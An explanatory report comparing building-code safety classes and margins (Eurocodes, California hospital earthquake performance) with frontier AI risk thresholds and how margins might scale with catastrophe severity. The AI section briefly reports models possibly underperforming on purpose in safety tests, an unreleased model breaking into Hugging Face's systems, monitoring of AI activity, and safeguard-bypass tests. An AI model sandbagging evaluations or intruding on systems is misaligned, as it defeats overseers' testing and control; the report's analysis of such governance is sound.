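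Each country can also choose among three formulas for combining loads. Compared with the formula above, the other two lower the average β to 3.51 and 3.48. Either reduction is about half the difference between adjacent classes, although the choice of formula has nothing to do with the consequences of failure.

*Reliability of structural members designed with the Eurocodes NDPs selected by EU*, by Markova, Sousa and colleagues, compares the national choices of 20 EU and other European states. It gives β for beams, columns, slabs, ties and walls in various materials. The lowest value was 2.9, for a Latvian steel and concrete slab in places such as theatres and churches, and the highest was 6.8, for a British masonry wall in a sports facility. The two cases also differ in material and use, so national rules explain only part of the gap.

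For the most common uses, reliability matched the recommended levels. Markova and colleagues singled out other cases for further study, mainly in buildings where crowds gather, such as theatres, sports facilities and concert halls. This is awkward for a system of classes because EN 1990 itself lists concert halls as an example of CC3.

Both studies address the worry about safety. Markova and colleagues point out that a whole structure is normally more reliable than any one of its members, and they consider the general level of safety good. Köhler and colleagues note that countries have used all three formulas for roughly 20 years without reports of more failures where the calculated β is lower. They object to uneven reliability mainly because it wastes material.

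The low failure rates are good evidence that ordinary buildings are safe enough, but they can't show whether the classes differ as intended. If 100,000 structures in each class exactly met their targets, about seven would fail in CC2 and one in CC3 over 50 years. Failures from human error would probably outnumber these in both classes.

### Hospitals after real earthquakes

The Northridge earthquake in Los Angeles on 17 January 1994 tested California's 1972 hospital law. *Seismic Safety in California Hospitals* (Tokas, 2019) gives inspectors' findings for 82 buildings at 23 hospital sites. A red tag meant people had to leave because of structural damage, and a yellow tag restricted the building's use.

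| Result | Before the law (51 buildings) | Under the law (31 buildings) |
|---|---|---|
| Red tag | 12 (24%) | 0 |
| Yellow tag | 17 (33%) | 1 (3%) |
| Green tag | 22 (43%) | 30 (97%) |
| Major damage to non-structural parts | 31 (61%) | 7 (23%) |

Older and newer buildings often stood on the same site, which makes the comparison fairer than one between different towns. But the table covers only sites where at least one building received a red or yellow tag, so its damage rates are probably too high for both groups. None of the 31 newer buildings received a red tag, but with so few buildings, the true rate could still be as high as about 9%.

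The newer hospitals differed from the older ones in much more than design force, because the law required stricter detailing, state checks of every design, tests of materials and continuous inspection during construction. Tokas, an official at the state agency that regulated hospital construction, credits the law with the improvement. The figures support that conclusion for the law as a whole, but engineers can't use them to isolate the effect of the importance factor. To do that, they would need to compare hospitals with offices of the same age, built to similar detailing rules and shaken equally hard.

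A hospital can survive an earthquake and still be unable to work normally, as happened at Olive View. The 1971 San Fernando earthquake wrecked the original hospital, and its replacement opened on the same site in 1987. During the 1994 Northridge earthquake, according to USGS's *Capturing Building Performance*, instruments there recorded horizontal accelerations close to 1 g at the ground and 2.3 g at the roof, where g is the acceleration of gravity. The frame suffered only minor damage, but a sprinkler system ruptured on the ground floor and interrupted the hospital's work.

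Accounts of the interruption differ. USGS calls it brief, and the Los Angeles Times' *Hospital Staffers Recall Terror of Sylmar Quake* reports that the hospital closed for less than two days. FEMA's *Critical Facility Seismic Mitigation* reports that it returned to full operation within four weeks. These accounts are compatible if the hospital reopened quickly and finished its repairs later. FEMA puts the damage at $6.6 million, or 11% of the replacement cost, based on a building that cost $48 million. But the Los Angeles Times' *New Quake-Proof Olive View Hospital Receives Its 1st Patients* gives the hospital's cost as $120 million, which would roughly halve the percentage.

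Other modern hospitals had the same kind of trouble as Olive View. California's legislature found that hospitals built under the 1972 law had very little structural damage in 1994, but that damage to power, water and architectural parts kept both old and new hospitals from operating. According to the California Code, that damage also led to evacuations and one death. RAND (2021) reports that 11 hospitals suffered structural damage or lost water or electricity.

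A stronger frame can make some of this damage worse. The Applied Technology Council's engineers note that stronger and stiffer buildings sway less but pass on higher accelerations. Equipment sensitive to acceleration is then more likely to break, so category IV's separate rules for equipment are even more necessary.

*Accessing acute care hospitals in the San Francisco Bay Area*, a study of how patients would reach hospitals after a large earthquake, models a hospital as working only if its structural and non-structural parts both work. For a given level of shaking, *Accessing acute care hospitals in the San Francisco Bay Area* treats the two as independent and multiplies their probabilities. As a rough illustration, 97% of the newer buildings at Northridge had green tags and 77% escaped major non-structural damage, so

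0.97 × 0.77 = 0.75

Making every frame perfect would raise this only from 75% to 77%, while making every pipe, ceiling and generator perfect would raise it to 97%. These figures show where further improvement would help most, but they are not estimates of how many hospitals stayed open, because major damage does not always close a hospital. California now rates hospital buildings separately for structural and non-structural performance, as HCAI's *Structural and Non-Structural Performance Categories* explains.

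The magnitude 7.8 and 7.5 earthquakes in Türkiye in February 2023 tested a different way of protecting hospitals. Several stood on isolation bearings, flexible supports that let the ground move beneath a building without shaking it as hard. KeAi's *How Earthquakes Impact Hospitals* (2023) describes an on-site damage survey by engineers from the China Earthquake Administration.

Qu, Wang and colleagues, who carried out the survey, report that all but one of the isolated buildings were usable immediately. Two hospital buildings with ordinary fixed bases also remained usable, although they were close to the fault. Two others had to suspend services because of extensive non-structural damage, which shows again that a hospital can close even though its structure has survived. The engineers arrived about seven weeks after the earthquakes and relied on hospital managers' accounts of what had happened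 at the start. The hospitals also experienced different levels of shaking, so the survey is not a clean comparison of the two designs.

### Mistakes that extra strength can't cover

The partial factors in EN 1990 do not account for gross errors, which cause most structural failures. In a 1976 study, Matousek and Schneider of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich analysed 800 cases of structural damage and traced most of them to human error. They judged that the next person to handle a project could have caught about a third of the mistakes by reading the documents carefully, and that additional checks could have caught more than half.

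How much extra strength helps depends on the size of the mistake. The table compares two versions of a structure when a mistake removes part of their strength. Both have a combined uncertainty σ of 0.2, but one has a β of 3.8 and the other is about 10% stronger, with a β of 4.3.

| Strength lost through a mistake | Failure probability, β of 3.8 before the mistake | Failure probability, β of 4.3 before the mistake |
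|---|---|---|
| None | 7 in 100,000 | 9 in a million |
| 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 99% | 96% |

A higher class gives useful protection against a moderate mistake, such as slightly too little reinforcement, but almost none against a very large one. In 1981, two walkways in the lobby of a Kansas City hotel fell onto a crowded dance and killed 114 people. A change to the hanger rods during the project had doubled the load on some connections, and investigators found that those connections had less than a third of the strength the city's code required. Raising the required strength by 10%, or even 50%, would not have prevented the collapse, because nobody had calculated the strength of the connections after the change.

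Mistakes can make the overall failure rate fall much less than the calculated rate. Suppose that mistakes cause 80% of failures among ordinary buildings and that the other 20% match the calculated 7 in 100,000 over 50 years. The total is then 35 in 100,000, of which mistakes account for 28. If the higher class cuts the calculated part to 0.9 but prevents no failures from mistakes, the total falls by only 17%, to 28.9. If the extra strength also prevents a third of the failures from mistakes, the total falls by 44%. Both reductions are far smaller than the eightfold reduction in the table of targets.

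Checking by independent engineers can reduce the larger part of this risk. If checking caught half of the fatal mistakes in the same example, and the extra strength affected only the calculated part of the risk, the total would fall by 57%. The Eurocodes' preference for quality control in the highest class therefore has a sound basis. Tokas attributes much of the reliability of California's hospitals to plan review and continuous inspection. The experience at Northridge fits this view, although it can't be used to separate the effect of inspection from that of stronger frames.

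### What a higher class costs

Designing a building to a higher class raises its cost by much less than the multiplier, because the frame is only part of the price. If the frame accounts for 15% of the construction cost, using 10% more material in the frame adds 1.5% to the total.

Larger increases in strength also cost relatively little in a new building. Keith Porter, an American earthquake engineer, has estimated that designing ordinary buildings for 50% more earthquake force would add roughly 1% to 3% to construction costs. A hospital's owner must also pay for things such as tested equipment, stronger anchors and continuous inspection.

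Strengthening an existing hospital is far more expensive. After the Northridge earthquake, California gave hospitals until 2008 to strengthen buildings at serious risk of collapse or stop using them for acute care. The state repeatedly extended the deadline, eventually to 2025 for some buildings. Tokas calls the cost of bringing pre-1973 buildings up to the level of new ones prohibitive, and the state created a less demanding category for them. FEMA expected more than $2 billion to be spent over up to 15 years on about 22 hospital complexes damaged in the earthquake, or roughly $90 million per complex. More than half of this was for new buildings.

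The best-known American estimate of the benefits is from the National Institute of Building Sciences. Its 2019 study, *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves*, found that designing new buildings beyond the code saves about $4 for every $1 spent. The ratio for earthquakes was also about four to one. The study counted extra strength only where it paid for itself, so the average does not justify the same increase everywhere. The estimate also covers strengthening ordinary buildings, not the step from category II to category IV.

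Preventing collapse would seldom justify the expense on its own. Suppose a higher category adds 2% to the cost of a building and cuts the chance of collapse over 50 years from 1% to 0.5%. Ignoring interest, preventing collapse recovers the extra cost only if a collapse costs at least four times as much as the building. A collapse that killed many patients could easily cost that much. For a warehouse with few workers, most of the benefit would have to come from lower repair bills and shorter closures after earthquakes that the building would have survived anyway.

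## How do limits on AI systems treat severity and margins today?

Public bodies write the safety rules for hospitals, dams and airliners, but AI developers mostly write their own. The practice spread after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to define the point at which a severe risk from a model would become intolerable without adequate safeguards (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The resulting limits are levels of capability or risk at which a developer is supposed to add safeguards, restrict access or stop.

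The design margin here is the gap between the limit and the point at which the risk becomes intolerable. Suppose a model would be too dangerous to release once it succeeded in half of its attempts to break into company networks. A developer that acts when the model succeeds in a third of them has some margin in case tests understate the model's ability or safeguards work less well than expected.

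### Why capability stands in for risk

In older industries, regulators often limit the probability of harm. Britain's nuclear regulator, for example, treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites these figures and finds that AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead.

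A developer can test before release whether a model can find flaws in software, but can't observe in advance how many criminals will use the model or how well their victims will defend themselves. Raman and colleagues warn that risk estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give a very broad range rather than a clear line. They accept capability as an imperfect proxy for risk.

A capability threshold doesn't account for who has access to the capability or what defences they face, though both affect how dangerous it is. Ziosi and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to justify how strong the safeguards should be. Classifying a dam by its height instead of by the people living below it has the same weakness.

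### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two tiers for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people would die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage would reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| General meaning | Makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous | Opens a new route to severe harm |
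| Biological example | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat |
| Cybersecurity example | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
| When misuse safeguards must be ready | Before release | During development |
| If OpenAI has not yet specified adequate safeguards | No release | No further development |

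The Critical tier partly reflects worse outcomes, since OpenAI expects that a new biological threat of this kind could kill millions of people. But the tier also depends on how new the danger is and how little human help the model needs. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

In both the High and Critical tiers, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The definitions set no maximum probability for either tier, and no margin that grows from High to Critical. One provision works like a margin, because it lets OpenAI use a cautious upper estimate of a model's ability if the model can deliberately underperform in safety tests. The size of that allowance depends on how much OpenAI trusts the tests, not on how many people the model could harm.

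OpenAI first used the Critical tier for a model called Astra. In August 2026, early evidence suggested that Astra might have reached that tier for cybersecurity. Separately, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the largest planned run. It also puts the computing power used for monitoring at about 20% of that used by the monitored activity.

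On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. In tests of attempts to bypass its cybersecurity restrictions, Astra had refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities and released the model two days after the announcement, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The precautions were substantial, but the announcement gives no minimum refusal rate for a Critical model. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how much margin the safeguards have, or whether it is larger than for a model in the High tier.

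Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, groups safeguards by stage: research, internal use and public release.

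### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's original 2023 policy was closer to a table of building classes. It matched each level of capability with a set of required safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing if it could not put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels".

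Anthropic substantially rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has sections on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with external review. In an earlier update, Anthropic had said it could still pause development even when the policy did not require it.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the three companies' thresholds. The April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The upper one covered help with weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. This is the clearest increase in severity between thresholds in any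 of the three companies' frameworks.

That version called for a compelling argument that a model did not significantly raise the chance of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe, rather than specifying which test results would mean that the model had crossed either threshold. Neither threshold includes a numerical margin, but developers sometimes use their judgement to leave one. Anthropic applied the lower threshold to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biology without definitive evidence that it met that level.

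An earlier series of Anthropic trials shows why a numerical margin would help. The trials measured how much a model improved people's plans for a biological attack, and Anthropic had set the warning level in advance at a twofold improvement. Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97. Anterola and colleagues point out that the trials were small and that Anthropic gave no confidence intervals. With even modest measurement error, the true value for Opus 4.5 could easily be above 2.

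Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, a model reaches the biological threshold if it gives people with low or medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The cybersecurity threshold is similar. Severity is therefore part of both definitions, but each area has only one level, with nothing like OpenAI's Critical tier above it. The company also sets alert thresholds, meant to give warning before a model reaches the main level. These act as a margin, but there is no higher level for which the margin could be larger.

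Differences between the frameworks can matter more than the tiers within them. Testers had two models released in April 2026 attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts. OpenAI rated the model High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and in six of ten in a later evaluation. These results triggered no threshold because Anthropic had removed cybersecurity from its policy's thresholds in February.

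### The European margin

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explicitly requires a safety margin. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and then allow a margin when they compare a model with that limit. Ziosi and colleagues list three things that the margin should account for:

- changes in the source of the risk, such as a model becoming more capable after its assessment
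- weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do
- weaknesses in the safeguards, which users might get round or switch off

All three are kinds of uncertainty, like σ in the formula for buildings. Under the code, the margin should also be appropriate for the risk. A company could therefore use a larger margin for a worse catastrophe, but the code has no rule for how much larger.

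The code does let companies express severity separately. Its examples of risk estimates include a matrix of probability and impact, and a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros. A company could use such a matrix to set a lower tolerable probability for a larger loss, then add a margin for uncertainty. Raman and colleagues had recommended a similar division in February 2025. They advised deciding what is intolerable by comparing likelihood with severity, and setting thresholds with enough margin to cover errors in estimating and reducing risk.

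Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave the margin out when they apply their thresholds. Many companies also judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline rises with every release, each model can seem to add little risk while the total keeps growing, and a margin measured from that baseline gives little protection against this.

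### The American laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, have the same main harm threshold, which Anterola and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In California, the harm must come from a single incident.

Each law therefore has one severity class for catastrophic harm, so a model that could help kill 60 people is in the same class as one that could help kill 60 million. Neither law sets a maximum probability for such harm or a margin below that maximum. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but the law does not require the framework to meet a common safety standard.

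The legal threshold is also far below the level OpenAI calls severe. An attack that killed 500 people would be catastrophic under either law but would not reach the thousands in OpenAI's definition. OpenAI says its safeguards also address lesser harms, but its tiers start with threats on the larger scale.

### Few companies state a tolerable probability

A safety margin has to be measured from a maximum acceptable risk, which most AI companies have not defined. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining this maximum, known as its risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable"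 without saying how to measure them.

Some of this may be because the risks are hard to estimate, but companies could do better with existing methods. A framework that combined the best company practice on each criterion would score 54%. The scores measure written commitments, and actual practice may be better or worse. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

### Deriving a limit from expected harm

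Anterola and colleagues tried to fill this gap by calculating limits from expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from a success:

expected harm = N × P × h

The harm that AI adds is the difference between the estimated harm with AI and without it. For cybercrime, the estimated damage without AI is $500 billion per year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add an estimated $67.9 billion per year.

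The paper compares this with a limit of $1 billion per year, borrowed from the American laws. To stay below it, a developer would have to reduce criminals' effective access to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of what a public release would give them. A limit of $500 million would require reducing it to about 0.74%. Internal use was the only option that clearly met the $1 billion limit. Access for vetted customers might also meet it, but only if independent audits showed that the vetting and monitoring worked well enough.

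These figures are illustrative, and the researchers assumed the values for how much each type of access reduces harm. The calculation also ignores AI's help to defenders. If defenders used AI to prevent three-quarters of the added harm from common crimes such as phishing, the total would fall to $30.7 billion, which would still put public release far over the limit.

The calculation contains no margin, but one could be added. If cybercrime without AI costs $1 trillion instead of $500 billion, the harm that AI adds doubles and the permitted access falls from 1.5% to 0.74%. A developer that designed its safeguards for 0.74% would be under the $1 billion limit even at the top of the confidence interval. This margin, a factor of two, would account only for uncertainty about the baseline.

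A cap on expected harm also implies that the tolerable probability of an event falls in proportion to its harm, as on a dam chart with a slope of −1. If one type of attack accounted for the whole $1 billion a year, an attack costing $10 billion could happen once in ten years on average, and one costing $1 trillion once in 1,000 years. But about $50 billion of the $67.9 billion comes from large numbers of relatively small crimes. A model could therefore exceed the cap without making any single catastrophe likely, so the result is a poor measure of the risk of the worst events.

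The researchers' proposed trigger for extra safeguards does not depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to act once its model's success rate on the 32-step attack, within a fixed computing budget, was distinguishable from zero. The researchers define this as a lower confidence bound above zero, to avoid relying on one lucky attempt. With the type of confidence interval they chose, however, a single success puts the lower bound above zero, so the rule is cautious but one lucky attempt could still trigger it.

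For biological attacks, they could not calculate a usable limit because sophisticated modern attacks have been so rare that there is almost nothing to check an estimate against. Instead, they describe a possible future rule in which experts would estimate how much a model raises the chance of completing an attack, and a computer would combine their estimates into a range. The rule would apply if the 90th percentile of that range exceeded a set level, such as a doubling, and the increase came from the stages that now hold attackers back, such as obtaining materials.

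Using the 90th percentile creates a margin that grows with uncertainty. Suppose the estimates follow a lognormal distribution. The rule then applies when the median estimate reaches

2 / exp(1.28σ)

If σ is 0.2, this is 1.55 times. If σ is 0.5, it is 1.05 times, so the developer would have to act when the model was probably giving very little help. The margin would be the same whether the weapon could kill 1,000 people or 1 million.

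For AI that speeds up AI research, the proposal sets the limit at a model that makes AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for three months or more. It drops expected harm as the basis for this limit because there is no precedent for estimating that harm.

### Tiers and margins without a rule to link them

The table compares these approaches. The company entries describe the threshold definitions in the versions discussed above.

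| Approach | Severity classes | Margin | Rule for a larger margin in a higher class |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two tiers, based partly on severity | Cautious estimate if a model may be underperforming in tests | None |
| Anthropic | Two for chemical and biological weapons | No stated figure | None |
| Google DeepMind | One each for biological threats and cyberattacks | Alert thresholds | None |
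| EU Code of Practice | Companies choose how to grade risks | Required, mainly to cover uncertainty | None |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | One | None | None |
| Anterola and colleagues | A continuous scale of expected harm | 90th percentile in the biological proposal | None |

A higher tier can still bring stricter treatment. OpenAI requires safeguards earlier for a Critical model, much as the Eurocodes require more independent checking for a concert hall than for a house. But none of these AI approaches sets a separate maximum probability for each level of severity, as the rules for airliners do, or has an equivalent of the importance factor for buildings.

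## Should the margin on an AI limit grow with the size of the catastrophe?

No current AI rule sets a larger margin for a worse catastrophe, but several researchers argue that AI limits should be stricter when the possible harm is greater. Some would lower the tolerable probability of a catastrophe, some would widen the margin below the limit, and others would require more testing. For a building, engineers can use a formula to convert a lower tolerable probability into a larger margin. The same formula works for an AI limit, but the uncertainty is so much larger that increasing the margin by 10% or 50% achieves little.

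### The case for stricter limits on worse harms

The more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) defends this principle against commentators who dismiss extreme risks from AI. Price takes a benchmark from commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and roughly three serious accidents a year, or about 1 serious accident per 10 million flights. Price offers this rate as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the whole human species.

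The comparison lacks a unit, because nothing in AI development corresponds to a flight. A limit of 1 in 10 million per released model would be extremely strict, but the same limit per conversation would permit 100 catastrophes a day if people held a billion conversations a day with chatbots. A tolerable probability for AI has to be defined for a stated period and scope, as it is for a building.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler and colleagues (2024) think it prudent to use a larger margin of safety for harms that are more consequential and harder to reverse. Overestimating risk delays a useful model, while underestimating it lets a dangerous model through. A regulator who fears underestimating risk more can create a margin by setting a stricter limit. The cost calculation for buildings supports their view, since a margin that is too small costs more than one that is too large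 by the same amount.

Some harms cannot be reversed. When a bank's safety buffers fail, a central bank can lend it money, but Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that there is no equivalent remedy for a misaligned AI system that has spread. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, notes that people learned to manage earthquakes, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error because these have happened many times. An existential disaster would destroy humanity or permanently and drastically limit its potential, so nobody could use the experience to prevent the next one.

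Bostrom does not discuss design margins, but the argument suggests that a worse catastrophe may need a larger margin because people know less about it, even if its tolerable probability is the same. Phishing and small break-ins produce data every day, so estimates of their harm should improve, but estimates of a catastrophe that has never happened are likely to stay much rougher.

### How large would the margin be?

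Suppose a regulator wants to keep the damage a model causes below $1 billion a year. Developers can only estimate the damage in advance, and the limit fails if a model passes but its true damage exceeds $1 billion. The margin is the factor by which the median estimate must stay below $1 billion. If the estimate's errors follow a lognormal distribution with spread σ, the margin is exp(3.09σ) for a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure and exp(3.72σ) for a 1 in 10,000 chance.

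The table also covers a power law, under which the chance that the true damage exceeds the estimate by more than a factor of m is 1/mᵏ. The last column shows the result if a regulator started from a 1 in 1,000 chance and multiplied the margin by 1.5, the American importance factor for hospitals.

| Uncertainty in the estimate | Margin for 1 in 1,000 | Margin for 1 in 10,000 | Ratio between the two | Chance of failure after multiplying by 1.5 |
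|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 0.2 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.13 | 1 in 6.5 million |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 22 | 41 | 1.9 | 1 in 4,200 |
| Lognormal, σ = 2.3 | 1,200 | 5,200 | 4.3 | 1 in 1,800 |
| Power law, k = 3 | 10 | 22 | 2.2 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Power law, k = 2 | 32 | 100 | 3.2 | 1 in 2,250 |
| Power law, k = 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,500 |

A σ of 0.2 is typical of a well-understood beam. With a σ of 1, the developer would have to act when the median estimate reached $45 million, or $24 million for the stricter probability. A σ of 2.3 means that estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten, and the developer would then have to act at about $800,000, or about $190,000 for the stricter probability.

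Published figures suggest that σ is at least 1 for cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues use a tenfold range for the annual cost of cybercrime without AI, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.7. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten simulated attacks, which gives a confidence interval of about 3% to 56% for its true success rate, or a σ of roughly 0.75. If these errors are independent, they combine to a σ of about 1. This leaves out other errors, such as those from using simulated attacks to predict real ones.

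Experts have sometimes been wrong by much more. According to Price, NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. Two shuttles were lost in the program's 135 flights, which fits the engineers' figure. A 1,000-fold error is three standard deviations if σ is 2.3, but nearly seven if σ is 1.

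Uncertainty usually affects the margin more than the consequence class does. Suppose one class of harm has a tolerable probability of 1 in 1,000 and a σ of 1, and a worse class has a tolerable probability of 1 in 10,000 and a σ of 2.3. The margin rises about 240 times, from 22 to 5,200. The stricter probability multiplies it by 1.9, and the greater uncertainty multiplies it by about 127. Better measurement can also offset a stricter class. Halving σ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the margin for 1 in 10,000 from 41 to 6.4, well below the 22 required for 1 in 1,000 with a σ of 1.

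The shape of the tail is harder to measure than σ. If the tolerable probability is 1 in 100, a lognormal distribution with a σ of 1 and a power law with a k of 2 both give a margin of about 10, and a regulator with a hundred past estimates to check could hardly tell which was right. But at one in a million, the lognormal margin is 116 and the power-law margin is 1,000. Each tenfold cut in the tolerable probability multiplies the power-law margin by the same factor, but multiplies the lognormal margin by a smaller factor each time.

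A regulator could therefore borrow the building codes' method but not their multipliers, because multiplying a margin by 1.5 cuts the probability of failure by a factor of 6,500 in the first row of the table and by a factor of less than two in the third.

### Counting severity twice

A limit may already reflect severity before anyone adds a margin. Under a cap on expected harm, for example, an event 100 times as harmful must already be 100 times less likely. If a regulator also makes the margin for the larger event big enough to cut its probability by another factor of ten, the tolerable probability is 1,000 times lower for 100 times the harm. On the charts for dams, that would be a slope of −1.5 instead of −1. The regulator would be paying more to prevent a dollar of damage from the large event than from the small one, perhaps without having decided to.

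Some governments want extra protection against very large disasters. They can express this openly by lowering the tolerable probability, and then calculate the margin from that probability and the uncertainty, so that severity enters the calculation only once. Koessler and colleagues' advice fits this approach, because the margin they describe comes from making the threshold stricter.

The same problem can arise with capability thresholds. If a company has already set its threshold for biological weapons unusually early because an engineered pandemic would be so deadly, adding a margin for severity would repeat the adjustment. Anterola and colleagues describe the companies' thresholds as ad hoc and say that the companies give little justification for them, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a threshold already allows for severity.

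### Losses without a limit

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that if a system had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity in a standard risk assessment would seem infinite. The cost equation for buildings doesn't work in that case.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the charts that plot failure probability against deaths. It makes the acceptable probability of catastrophe proportional to D^(−α), where D is the possible damage and α is at least 1. As AI becomes more capable, D grows, so the acceptable probability approaches zero. The error in aligning the system would then have to approach zero too.

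That conclusion assumes that damage has no upper limit. If only people now alive count, the number of deaths cannot exceed about 8 billion. The Bureau of Reclamation's chart for dams starts at 1 in 10,000 a year for ten deaths. Extending it to 8 billion deaths with a slope of −1 gives a tolerable probability of 1 in 8 trillion a year. With a slope of −2, it is about 1 in 6 billion trillion. Both probabilities are above zero, but nobody could show that a system met either one. Including future generations would make them smaller still.

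Feakins and colleagues suggest the British principle that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Those responsible for a system must keep reducing a risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it was worth. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), a guide for pipeline operators, traces the principle to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, where the Court of Appeal held in 1949 that cost carries less weight as the risk grows. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, does not consider whether the operator can afford a measure, so a small company has to meet the same standard as a large one. Under UK Ministry of Defence guidance, effort should be proportionate to both the likelihood of accidents and the severity of the worst one.

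ALARP therefore already becomes more demanding as severity grows, but it does not solve the problem of an infinite loss. If the loss is infinite, any measure that makes it less likely has infinite benefit, and no finite cost is disproportionate. Taken literally, the principle would forbid deployment as long as any further measure was possible. It is more useful as a practical test, since engineers can list the remaining measures and their costs without putting a price on extinction. Koessler and colleagues note that many industries combine ALARP with an upper limit above which no saving can justify the risk. A regulator can choose such a limit without pricing the loss, but the choice is then a political judgement. Existing limits offer little guidance, because for accidents killing 1,000 people they range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

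Critics also object that if tiny probabilities matter whenever the possible loss is large enough, anyone could block any project by imagining a sufficiently terrible outcome, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price replies that this does not apply to AI at present, because experts give probabilities of disaster that are far from tiny. His reply is a good answer to people who would ignore the risk, but it also makes the exact severity steps less important for now. A 5% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable under every rule for dams, reactors or aircraft, whether the catastrophe killed thousands of people or everyone.

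### When the safety argument is wrong

A calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full probability of a catastrophe X as

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where A means that the argument is sound. A safety report normally gives only P(X | A), the probability if its own reasoning is right.

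In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also 1 in 1,000, the total probability is just over one in a million. That is about 1,000 times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Reducing the reported figure tenfold would therefore barely change the total.

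A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a model of biomedical journals which estimates that 1 to 10 papers in 1,000 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though lives are at stake. Safety arguments for AI are newer than those for drugs, and no catastrophes have occurred to test them against, so their error rate could well be higher.

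Extra uncertainty could mean that the true risk is lower than estimated as well as higher, but Ord and colleagues argue that a probability of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. They add that the problem can be reduced with a second argument based on different reasoning, because both would have to be wrong. If each has a 10% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1%.

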